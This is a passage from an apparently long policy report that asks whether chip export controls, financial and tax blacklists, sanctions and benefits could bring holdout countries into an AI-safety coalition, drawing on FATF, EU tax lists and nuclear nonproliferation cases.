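Sixteen chips together manage 6.4 × 10^15, so they need about 1.56 × 10^8 seconds, or five years. A thousand chips need 29 days. (Scher and colleagues' estimates, two years and 12 days, are shorter because they assume 50% use and a speed that H100s reach only with less precise arithmetic.)

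If better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, it falls by a factor of 27 in three years. The same 16 chips could then train a model that matches today's 10^24 FLOP model in about 67 days.

The requirement falls at an uncertain rate. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it halves about every eight months for language models, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The table applies these rates to a run that starts three years from now.

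| Compute needed for the same capability | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 5 years | 29 days |
| Halves every 14 months | 304 days | 5 days |
| Halves every 8 months | 80 days | 31 hours |
| Falls threefold a year | 67 days | 26 hours |
| Halves every 5 months | 12 days | 5 hours |

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that many of the largest gains in efficiency appear only at large scale, and that small models have improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. A holdout with 16 chips might therefore gain less than the table suggests, though one that copied a leading model through distillation might gain more.

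A coalition can't expect to keep every holdout from getting 16 chips. Even an order of 1,000 is small compared with the 150,000 that BIS approved for Tencent. At the H100's speed, those 150,000 chips could reach California's 10^26 threshold in about 19 days. The November rule has a similar gap, because a Chinese company renting just under its threshold could do 10^24 FLOP in 38 days and repeat a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about four months.

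Chip controls are much better at keeping a holdout behind the frontier than at stopping it from ever training a dangerous model, because each new frontier model needs more compute than the last. They also limit how widely a holdout can use any model it has. A laboratory with 16 chips might eventually train something dangerous, but it could not run thousands of copies at once.

### Checking where chips are

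Smuggling would be harder if a chip's location could be verified. The simplest method uses the time signals take to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the reply. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away.

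A slow reply proves much less, because the network might be busy. A smuggled chip might also stop replying, so the check works best if a failure to reply has consequences, such as an inspection or an end to the buyer's supply. Someone who extracted the secret key could answer from another machine.

Nvidia announced location software for its chips in December 2025, but customers choose whether to install it. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in March 2026, would push exporters towards stronger location safeguards. Buyers may resist. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained tracking or shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied.

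Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show who is using it or what for. A correctly registered chip in Malaysia could be training a model for a company in Beijing. Some existing chips can prove which firmware they are running, but a coalition would need to verify the training itself. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in 2023 in which chips would occasionally save a record of the model's weights, and inspectors would later check that the developer's account of the training run reproduces those records. The flexible hardware guarantees mentioned earlier would go further by using a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case to enforce agreed limits. Neither approach is in routine use, and both would do little about the millions of chips already sold.

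### Denying a rival and rewarding a rule-keeper

The earlier inequality assumed that a government escapes the penalty by joining. If it might lose access to chips anyway, joining is worth less. Let q be the chance of denial if it stays out and r the chance if it joins. It then stays out while

G + C > B + (q − r)P

With the earlier values (G = 4, C = 2, B = 1 and P = 8), the government joins only if joining cuts the chance of denial by more than 62.5 percentage points, for example from 95% to 25%. But if the coalition will deny it chips whatever it does, q and r are both 1 and the penalty cancels out. The government then stays out because 6 is greater than 1, even if P rises from 8 to 80.

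China is in roughly that position. The November rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese law requiring every frontier model to pass a safety evaluation would not change the restrictions. The conditions on H200 sales cover the buyer's customers and the chip's performance, but not whether the buyer tests its models. The two House chairmen want to end Beijing's access to American and allied technology altogether.

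The diffusion rule came closer to a conditional offer because it let a government double its allowance by signing an agreement. But the agreement was about keeping chips and technology from unauthorized users. The clearest case of a control tied to safety is the June order against Anthropic, which ended within three weeks, after the company had added safeguards. However, Anthropic is an American company with no practical way to refuse, and the order was unpublished, so foreign governments could not use it to work out what standard they had to meet.

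A conditional export control would need a public standard and a promise of licences for any country that met it, roughly as in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. The United States would find this promise hardest to make to China, which it wants to keep behind for other reasons, and China would find it hard to believe.

The promise is much more believable for a country such as Brazil or Malaysia, which imports its advanced chips and which the United States does not want to shut out permanently. These are probably the holdouts that chip controls could persuade, as long as they have no other supplier. Huawei has so far had few chips to export. If that changes while China is outside the coalition, a country that fails the safety standard could buy from Huawei instead.

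## Do financial and tax blacklists make countries comply?

Chip controls require officials to grant or refuse licences for particular sales. A financial blacklist takes much less government work because private banks impose most of the penalty. An international body names the countries with weak rules against money laundering, and banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries as riskier. The EU has tried something similar with tax havens. Both kinds of list have led governments to pass laws and join agreements, but there is much less evidence that this changed what people did with their money.

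### How a country gets on a list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for governments, which include making money laundering a crime, having banks identify their customers and recording who really owns each company. It also assesses how well countries meet these standards. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the procedure. About five experts in law, finance and law enforcement visit the country for around ten working days. They then take at least 27 weeks to finish their report and discuss it with the government. FATF's plenary meeting decides the final text. FATF updates its two public lists every February, June and October.

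A country on the grey list has serious faults but has promised to fix them by agreed dates. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 places in June, including Monaco, Kuwait, Haiti and South Sudan. The black list is for countries that have made too little progress or will not cooperate, and it contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

Blacklisting has formal consequences. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025) asks all countries to end their banks' relationships with North Korean banks and to refuse Iranian banks new branches. It asks only for closer checks for Myanmar. Grey-listing carries no formal penalty. FATF (2026) does not call for extra checks on grey-listed countries, and its standards do not provide for cutting off whole classes of customers.

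### Why banks react without an order

Most banks cannot make payments worldwide on their own. A bank in Nairobi that wants to send dollars keeps an account with a larger "correspondent" bank, perhaps in New York, which makes the payment for it. If the money turns out to come from crime, American authorities may fine the correspondent far more than it earned from the account. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012 over failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money through it.

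Suppose the New York bank earns $60,000 a year from the account. If Kenya's place on the grey list adds $80,000 a year to the cost of compliance checks, the bank will probably close the account, even if it thinks the Nairobi bank is honest.

Much of the reaction is automatic. Many banks screen payments with software that holds a risk rating for each country, and according to Lagarda and Verastegui they typically update the ratings only when FATF publishes its lists. When a country's rating worsens, payments that used to go through automatically wait for an employee to review them. National regulators add some pressure. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the US Treasury's financial crimes unit told banks to consider FATF's position on each country when reviewing their policies. HM Treasury also advised British firms after the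 February 2026 update.

Trager and colleagues feared that each government would leave punishment to others. Banks don't have this problem, because a bank that drops a risky customer saves money whatever other banks do. In the earlier inequality, q is high, though P may be fairly small.

### How much money stays away?

Estimates of how much grey-listing affects financial flows vary widely. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a study for the International Monetary Fund, found a very large fall in the money that foreigners put into grey-listed countries. Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller fall. Earlier studies by Robert Kudrle and by a team led by Olga Balakina found little or no effect, while others by Julia Morse and by a team led by Matthew Collin found clear effects on particular kinds of flow.

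| Study | Data | Result for listed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle, 2009 | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on their share of offshore banking |
| Balakina and colleagues, 2016 | 126 countries, 29 of them listed; annual, 2000–2015 | No consistent effect on bank flows |
| Collin and colleagues, 2016 | Monthly counts of cross-border payments, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received; no consistent effect on payments sent |
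| Morse, 2019 | 39 countries, 10 of them listed; 2010–2015 | Bank inflows down by 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81 countries, 28 of them listed; quarterly, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows down by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries, 45 of them listed; mostly quarterly, 2000–2024 | Bank and capital inflows down by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

The last two results are percentages of a country's quarterly output, which are easy to mistake for percentages of annual output. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, 7.6% is $1.9 billion a quarter, and the lower range is $325 million to $650 million.

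Some of the gap between the two studies' estimates probably comes from the length of the period each counts. Kida and Paetzold's main estimate covers the three quarters before a listing and the three after. The fall shrank to 4.8% when they used one quarter on each side and grew to 8.2% when they used four. A longer period includes investors who react early or late, but also more of a country's other troubles. They also had few listings. Only about 0.7% of their observations came from periods around a listing, and the plausible range runs from 4.6% to 10.5%. Lagarda and Verastegui had more listed countries and compared countries within the same quarter, not just the same year, which better removes shocks that hit every country at once.

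Several of the earlier studies used annual data, in which a drop lasting a few months is hard to see. The results also depend on the choice of controls. Even in Lagarda and Verastegui's data, the fall in bank inflows is statistically significant only when they control for factors such as American interest rates. They let an algorithm choose the controls, which makes it harder to pick the ones that give a striking result, but a sceptic could still be uneasy that the finding depends on them.

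The study's most convincing evidence comes from the listing date. When a listing was published, bank inflows fell by about 1.25% of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by about 1.4%. The study then reassigned the listings to other FATF publication dates 500 times, and the resulting estimates clustered around zero. Investors can usually see a listing coming once the experts have visited, so a sudden fall on the day of publication suggests that banks were responding to the list and not just to bad news about the country.

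Lagarda and Verastegui put the total effect at around 1% of annual GDP. The cost to a government is well below the headline figures, because a country that borrows $1 billion less also owes $1 billion less, so the effect is not lost income. Some of the money may also have arrived through informal channels that the data miss.

Only 40–70% of the lost inflows return when a country leaves the grey list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. A government that complies before FATF lists it avoids the whole loss, while one that complies afterwards recovers about half. The first has between 1.4 and 2.5 times as much to gain from complying, so a credible threat to list a country should do more than the listing itself. (More of the money may return later, since the study looks only at the year or so after a country leaves.)

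### Monaco's way off the grey list

FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024. Over the next two years Monaco hired more investigating judges and prosecutors, expanded its financial intelligence unit, imposed more penalties on firms that broke the rules, and seized more property it suspected came from crime. In June 2026 FATF judged the action plan substantially complete and called for an on-site visit to check that the reforms were real. Monaco left the list on 30 October (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*). Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo left the same day, after two to four years on it.

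Most countries take much longer than that to get off the EU's airline list. Monaco could easily afford the extra staff, and its economy depends on rich foreigners and their banks. Haiti has been on the grey list since June 2021 and has missed all its deadlines, in circumstances that FATF describes as challenging. Its government has lost control of much of the capital city, and grey-listing will not supply it with prosecutors.

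The black list has achieved even less. FATF has called for measures against North Korea since 2011, yet it reports that the country's connections to the financial system have increased. Myanmar's action plan expired in 2021. In October 2025 FATF said it would consider harsher measures if the country made no further progress by February, but a year later it was still asking only for closer checks.

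### The OECD and EU lists of tax havens

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began publishing a list of tax havens in 2000. By 2017 only Trinidad and Tobago was left on the list, and the OECD stopped publishing it, according to *Effective Tax Blacklists* (Laffitte and Montagner, 2025). Havens did not have to do much to get off the list. In 2009, for instance, the OECD treated a haven as meeting its standard once it had signed 12 agreements to share tax information on request. Some havens reached 12 partly by signing with one another, or with Greenland and the Faroe Islands.

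The economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman studied bank deposits after these agreements and found that many tax evaders moved their money to havens that had no agreement with their home country, rather than bringing it back.

The EU published its own blacklist in December 2017, along with a grey list of places that had promised reforms. Each member state must apply at least one of four "defensive measures" to blacklisted places. A state can refuse to let companies deduct payments to those places as costs, tax the income of subsidiaries there, withhold tax on money going there, or limit the tax exemption for dividends coming back. Suppose a French company pays €10 million to a subsidiary in a blacklisted haven for the use of a brand name. At France's 25% rate, deducting that payment saves the company €2.5 million in tax, which it loses if France refuses the deduction.

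Collin (2020), in *Does the threat of being blacklisted change behavior?*, tested the effect on governments by comparing countries just above and just below the EU's cutoffs for screening. In 2016 the European Commission ranked countries on their economic ties with the EU, their financial activity and their stability, and converted each rank to a percentage, with lower percentages for higher ranks. It selected countries below 60 on the first measure, 40 on the second and 70 on the third. A country scoring 59, 39 and 69 therefore qualified for screening, while a nearly identical one scoring 61, 41 and 71 did not. Any large difference between such countries afterwards probably came from the screening, since both faced the same general pressure to reform.

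The EU exempted some places, including its own members, and selected 81 others. About half of those 81 were on the first grey list, and another 15% were on the blacklist.

Screening had its clearest effect on membership of the Inclusive Framework, the forum in which countries commit to minimum standards against corporate tax avoidance. Near the cut-offs, screening raised the chance of joining by at least 70 percentage points in most versions of the test. A comparison of all screened and unscreened places found an increase of 30 points. Collin estimates that around 17 of the forum's 137 members joined because of the EU. Most of the effect near the cut-offs had appeared by the summer of 2017, months before the EU named any jurisdiction, which is consistent with the threat of being listed mattering more than the listing itself.

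Screened countries were also far more likely to have had their tax rules reviewed and to have no harmful tax regime left. But a country counted as a success on this measure only if the EU or OECD had reviewed it, and screening led to reviews. Some of the gain may therefore reflect more inspection rather than more reform. Collin found no reliable improvement in average scores for transparency or measures against tax avoidance. However, only 40 to 80 countries were close enough to the cut-offs to compare, so the test could have missed any change that wasn't very large.

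### Compliance on paper

Joining a forum requires little of a country if no further action follows. A later version of Collin's study, summarised by Laffitte and Montagner, found that blacklisting had no significant effect on offshore wealth, foreign investment or the profits that companies shift to havens. One reason may be that blacklisted places account for only about 1% of the profits that multinational companies earn abroad, according to Laffitte and Montagner's own figures. France has had its own blacklist since 2010, but firms' ownership links to a fixed set of listed countries did not decline. Their links to the countries on the list at any given time declined only because France had removed some countries from it.

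FATF has found the same gap between laws and results. Its 2022 review reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed were at best moderately effective at getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering.

Iran tried a purely legal step in 2025, when it told FATF that it had ratified the UN convention against organised crime. FATF kept Iran on the black list, saying that Iran's reservations to the convention were too broad and that it still had not completed most of the action plan it accepted in 2016.

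Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, posing as customers who wanted to hide their identity. Firms in tax havens were more likely to ask for proper identification than firms in the United States. The havens had been under pressure from the lists for a decade, so this result is some evidence that pressure can change firms' conduct as well as the law, though the experiment could not separate the effect of the lists from other causes.

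FATF now puts more weight on results, so Monaco had to show more seizures and penalties as well as new statutes. This makes compliance harder to fake, but FATF mostly counts what officials do. Lagarda and Verastegui say their study does not measure whether laundering fell. A government could raise prosecutions by pursuing easy cases, and an AI regulator could likewise complete fifty model evaluations a year using tests that no model would fail.

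Ecuador got a much clearer result by targeting companies, which did not require any haven to change its laws. In 2015 it put an extra tax on firms whose ultimate owners were in blacklisted countries. According to Laffitte and Montagner, the firms switched almost completely to owners elsewhere, and their reported profits and tax bills rose.

### Who could play the banks' part for AI?

A list of countries with poor AI rules would need private firms willing to act on it. Banks suit this role because their own regulators can fine them and because business with a small foreign bank rarely earns enough to justify the trouble. The listed country also has to need the services those firms provide. Lagarda and Verastegui found that bank inflows fell by 2.1% of quarterly GDP in countries very open to trade and by 1.5% in less open ones.

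Cloud companies are the closest equivalent to banks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out a large share of the world's AI chips, and the American rule of November 2026 already gives data centres a reason to find out who their customers are. But a frontier developer is a large customer. The New York bank gave up $60,000 a year, whereas a cloud company might have to give up $500 million, and it would pay for many checks before giving up that much. All three companies also sell their own AI models, so they might be too quick to drop a competitor. A holdout with its own data centres would hardly be affected.

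Chip sellers could hurt a holdout most, but they have the least reason to stop selling to it voluntarily. Nvidia earns a large profit on every chip and has argued publicly against export limits, so it would probably keep selling to a country on a published blacklist. Governments would have to forbid the sales, and the coalition would again be relying on chip export controls.

Insurers might respond more like banks. They have little experience of AI disasters to help them price the risk, so a list of badly regulated countries would be a convenient shortcut. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A company that couldn't insure its product would find it harder to sell to large businesses, though a state laboratory doesn't need insurance.

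Laffitte and Montagner cite a study finding that the first EU tax blacklist reduced the market value of companies linked to the listed jurisdictions by $56 billion. They also discuss Sharman's work on the lists of the 2000s, which describes how havens that relied on large institutional investors, such as the Cayman Islands and Mauritius, began to comply before they had lost any money. A small country trying to attract foreign AI laboratories might also comply early, because those laboratories have to raise billions of dollars. A government that funds its own models would have less to fear from being listed.

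The coalition could also give cloud companies the same motive as banks by fining them if they supply a developer from a listed country without checking what the developer is training. The fine would have to outweigh the value of the customer's business, and a government with power over the company would have to impose it. For the biggest cloud companies, that mainly means the United States.

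## Do sanctions stop a determined government?

A blacklist leaves each bank to decide whether a country's business is worth the risk, whereas under sanctions a government orders its own people and companies to stop trading with the country, lending to it or moving its money. Governments have used sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes for half a century, so we know something about how they affect a government that badly wants a dangerous technology. Sanctions have rarely ended a programme already under way, but the threat of them has probably kept some other countries from starting one, mainly countries that depended on the United States.

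### Trade, financial and secondary sanctions

Trade sanctions ban imports from the target, exports to it, or both. An export ban withholds goods the target needs, and an import ban cuts its income. Financial sanctions freeze the target's assets abroad and forbid banks from handling its payments, which can also stop trade that remains legal, because nobody can pay for it. Both kinds of sanctions normally bind only people and firms under the sanctioning government's authority, so the target can look for other partners.

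Secondary sanctions are penalties on those other partners. Suppose a refinery in Asia saves $50 million a year by buying discounted Iranian oil. No American takes part, and the purchase is legal where the refinery operates. The US government then threatens to cut the refinery off from any bank that does business in the United States. If losing those banks would cost the refinery $300 million a year, it will stop buying. But a small refinery that sells only at home has little to lose, and independent Chinese refineries of this kind became Iran's main customers in the years before the 2026 war.

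Secondary sanctions can override the wishes of allied governments. In 2018 the EU forbade its companies to obey renewed American sanctions on Iran, but the French oil company Total still pulled out of a large Iranian gas project.

### How often do sanctions work?

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) studied 174 sanctions cases from the twentieth century and judged about a third of them at least partly successful. The success rate was about half for modest demands, such as releasing a prisoner, and around 30% for major policy changes.

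*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target met the demand, and from 1 to 4 on how much sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success. If a target conceded everything (4) but sanctions made little difference (2), the case scores 8 and does not count as a success. A partial concession (3) to which sanctions contributed substantially (3) scores 9 and does.

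In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He thought force or the threat of force had decided 18 of the others. Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that they had asked whether sanctions helped and had never claimed that sanctions worked alone. Elliott's standard suits a coalition better, since a coalition would rarely rely on sanctions alone, but the standard leaves more to the scorer's judgement.

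Counts of this kind also tend to miss governments that backed down, or never misbehaved, because they expected sanctions. For example, suppose 20 governments each value a nuclear weapon at 10. Fourteen of them trade heavily with the United States and would lose 15 from sanctions. The other six expect to lose only 4, but one of them would actually lose 12.

If nobody expects sanctions, all 20 start programmes. The United States then imposes sanctions on all of them and 15 give up, a success rate of 75%. If everybody expects sanctions, the 14 vulnerable governments never start. The United States imposes sanctions on the other six and only the mistaken one gives up, a success rate of 17%. This drop is what statisticians call a selection effect. Five programmes survive in both cases, so we can't use the lower rate to judge whether sanctions are a worse policy.

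### Miller's study of nuclear programmes

Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that the record on nuclear weapons has been distorted in this way since the late 1970s. Before then, a government could reasonably doubt that the United States would punish it for seeking a bomb. From 1976, Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries that traded, without proper inspections, in the technology for making bomb material, and the United States began to use sanctions regularly.

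Miller tested the argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, checking whether those that relied more on the United States for trade or security were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the threat of sanctions had become credible. Miller also compiled a list of American nonproliferation sanctions and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. Dependent states largely stopped starting weapons programmes after the late 1970s. The governments that still started them were insulated and inward-looking, and sanctions did not stop those governments.

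Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XI-9*, debate Miller's later book on the same subject, in which sanctions on existing programmes succeeded in only three of 22 cases. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, highlights Miller's two explanations for the exceptions, and in both, sanctions worked because a government had miscalculated. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before the American threat was credible, so the pressure took them by surprise. Iraq, and Iran for a time, faced harsher penalties than they expected.

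The other reviewers doubt that American sanctions deserve so much credit. Julia Macdonald points out that the main exporters of nuclear technology began coordinating their controls in the same years, so the two effects are hard to separate. Miller replies that export controls should have slowed every country, but several countries have started programmes since the late 1970s, and none of them was firmly aligned with the United States.

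That is a good answer on export controls, but American protection could also explain the pattern. A country with American troops on its soil depends on the United States and has less need for a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan give Miller some support, because both sought weapons in the early 1970s while under American protection, though both had reason to fear losing that protection. Miller counts only nine allied or non-aligned states that pursued weapons after 1964, too few for any statistical method to cleanly separate three or four explanations.

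Andrew Coe accepts that sanctions worked but thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union's role. If the United States had let its allies build nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have let its own allies do the same, and both would have lost influence. The two governments therefore cooperated to stop any other country from building them. On this view, American sanctions achieved as much as they did partly because the Soviet Union was not helping the targets.

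Jayita Sarkar objects that the United States often ignored its own policy. For example, it tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Miller agrees that enforcement was uneven but says it was much stricter than before 1964, when Washington had considered helping some allies get the bomb.

### How the nuclear treaty deals with outsiders

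Nearly every country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty sets no penalty for staying out. Its main provision on outsiders is the export rule that Belfield borrows for AI chips. At first, that rule required inspections only of the material and equipment that members had supplied, so an outsider could run an inspected foreign reactor beside an uninspected one of its own.

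In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on a list of sensitive goods and the conditions for selling them. The group has 48 member governments and decides by consensus. Its guidelines are not legally binding, so each member has to apply them through its own export law.

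The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not close the gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, when its members agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless the IAEA could inspect all of that country's nuclear facilities. The rule hurt India, whose reactors were running at about half capacity by 2008 for lack of uranium, but it did not make India sign the treaty or give up its weapons.

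In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India from the rule. India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its pause in nuclear testing. Inspectors gained access to reactors that had been closed to them, which was a real benefit. But after waiting 34 years, India got most of the trade that members enjoy and kept its bombs. Pakistan wanted the same terms and did not get them.

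The exemption reduced the penalty for India and probably weakened the rule for others. Any holdout that a powerful member wants as a partner can now hope for its own exemption. An AI coalition could limit this damage by publishing the conditions for an exemption in advance and applying them to everyone.

### Taiwan, North Korea and Iran

| | Taiwan | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the governments applying pressure | Very high: American weapons and reactor fuel | Very low, except on China | Moderate: foreign banks and oil customers |
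| Main pressure | American threats in the 1970s and 1988 | UN sanctions from 2006, severe only from 2016 | UN sanctions from 2006; much harsher American and European ones from 2012 |
| Result | Ended its programme in 1988 | Six nuclear tests by 2017 | Accepted limits in 2015 and exceeded them from 2019 |

Taiwan bought weapons and the fuel for its nuclear power stations from the United States, so Washington could do it great harm without a public embargo. Even so, the United States needed two attempts and an informant to stop Taiwan's nuclear weapons program. Taiwan had begun work on a bomb after China's first test in 1964. It promised to stop in 1976 but later resumed some of the work in secret. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist working for the CIA, told the American government how far this work had gone, and he left for the United States in January 1988. Taiwan then shut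 down the reactor that could have supplied its plutonium.

North Korea had much less to lose. The Security Council first imposed sanctions five days after the country's first nuclear test in 2006, too late to prevent a bomb. The harshest measures, including bans on buying its coal and textiles, came a decade later. China accounts for over 90% of North Korea's recorded trade and has never been willing to enforce sanctions strictly enough to endanger the North Korean government. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

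An earlier bargain did more than sanctions to slow North Korea's nuclear programme. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years in exchange for promises of fuel, reactors and better relations. Miller notes in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that the United States repeatedly delayed these benefits and that North Korea then started a secret enrichment programme.

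Of the sanctions imposed on an existing programme, those on Iran came closest to success. The first UN measures achieved little, but in 2012 a European embargo and American secondary sanctions cut Iran's oil exports by about half. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to get rid of about 98% of its enriched uranium and accept close inspection in return for sanctions relief. Sanctions helped bring about the deal, but it also helped that the United States dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether.

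The United States left the deal in 2018, although CNAS notes that the evidence showed Iran was still complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Britain, France and Germany then used "snapback", a procedure in the 2015 deal that no country could block, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* explains. The old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Only four members voted to do so, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*, and the sanctions returned in late September 2025.

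Sanctions on Iran have not brought the IAEA's inspectors back. Iran has refused them access to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and it told the agency in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". But the past eighteen months are a poor test of sanctions, because Iran has also faced war and a naval blockade.

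### Would the sanctions end if the target complied?

Like chip controls, sanctions lose their force if the target expects them to continue whatever it does. Writing for CNAS, Miller argues that the United States has given its adversaries good reason to expect this. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 war but remained under crippling sanctions until an American-led invasion in 2003. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003 in exchange for sanctions relief and informal assurances about its security. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

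Suppose sanctions relief is worth $8 billion a year to a government, and giving up its programme would cost it $40 billion once. If the government sees a 10% chance each year that the sanctions will return, it can expect about ten years of relief, worth $80 billion, and should accept the deal. At 25%, it can expect only four years, worth $32 billion, and should refuse. Harsher sanctions would increase the yearly value of relief but not how long the government can expect it to last.

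Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that measures which make a threat more believable tend to make the accompanying promise of restraint less believable. Snapback, for example, reassured Western governments that they could punish Iran quickly, but it also meant Iran could lose its UN sanctions relief within a month.

In June 2026, the United States and Iran tried another exchange, in which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions (Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026)). The United States issued a 60-day licence for Iranian oil sales, which it linked to inspections and safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz (Pakistan Today's *US allows Iranian oil sales during Tehran talks* (2026)). It cancelled the licence about two weeks later, after Iran attacked three tankers (CBS News' *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting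 Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers* (2026)).

By October, Iran wanted any settlement to lift the blockade, waive sanctions and release its frozen assets, and its security chief said talks would not begin until Washington had met Iran's conditions (Dominican Republic Post, *Iran's enriched uranium re-emerges as point of contention in US talks*, 2026). In early December, President Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

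The United States had an understandable reason to cancel the licence, but sanctions relief is easily lost when it depends on several disputes at once. Miller recommends putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes, delivering relief promptly and involving Congress early, so that the next president is less likely to undo the deal. An AI coalition could likewise promise to lift its AI sanctions once inspectors confirm compliance, even if it still has other disputes with the holdout. Its members would find that promise hard to keep if the holdout invaded a neighbour.

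### What carries over to AI?

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) looks for lessons for AI in agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on arms exports, and examines how countries broke them. It stresses verification, incentives to join and effective enforcement, among other things. Miller's findings suggest that enforcement will work very unevenly, and mostly before a programme begins.

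Countries that buy their chips abroad, rent foreign cloud services and rely on American defence are in a position like Taiwan's. A clear threat, made before they invest in a frontier laboratory, might be enough to deter them. The coalition would then mostly impose sanctions on countries that depend on it very little, so its record would look poor even if the policy was working. But the temptation to build a frontier laboratory is greater than the temptation to build nuclear weapons, because a laboratory might make its host country rich, whereas a bomb programme earns no money.

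Sanctions are also slow. Iran accepted limits more than eight years after the first UN sanctions, while a frontier data centre can be built in about four months. Even snapback took 30 days, about as long as 1,000 H100s would need for a training run at the limit Scher and colleagues propose, and it only restored measures that diplomats had written years earlier. An AI coalition would have to agree on its sanctions in advance and have them start automatically. Late sanctions would still do some good, because a frontier laboratory needs new chips every few years to keep up, whereas a country that already has a bomb can keep it without foreign suppliers.

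A threat deters only a government that expects to be caught. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience and look for rare materials, yet they can still fail to locate a whole plant. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, and the IAEA still did not know its exact location 17 months later, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Unlike a nuclear test, a training run leaves no public proof that a country has broken the rules, so governments that did not want to impose sanctions could dispute the evidence for months.

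The most promising difference from nuclear weapons programmes, which governments run, is that private companies do most frontier AI work. A company needs investors, customers and banks, so a coalition could put sanctions on the laboratory itself and spare the rest of the country. Companies can also move, as the AI company Manus did in 2025 when it took its headquarters from China to Singapore, where it could more easily raise foreign money and use American models. Sanctions might push a laboratory from one holdout to another, but they might also push it into the coalition, if members promised to lift the sanctions once it had moved and passed their tests. A laboratory owned by a government or an army could not accept that offer.

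## Can benefits bring holdouts in?

A coalition can offer holdouts something new, such as money, technology or a say in the rules, whereas lifting sanctions only gives them back what they had before. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, combined such benefits with penalties for outsiders, and every UN member has joined it. The combination seems to have worked on governments that mainly objected to the cost of the rules. Frontier AI is a harder case because much of what a coalition could offer would also help a government build dangerous systems.

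### What the Montreal Protocol offered and withheld

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. These gases drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. They do the same damage wherever they are released, so each country benefits when others cut their emissions, whether or not it cuts its own.

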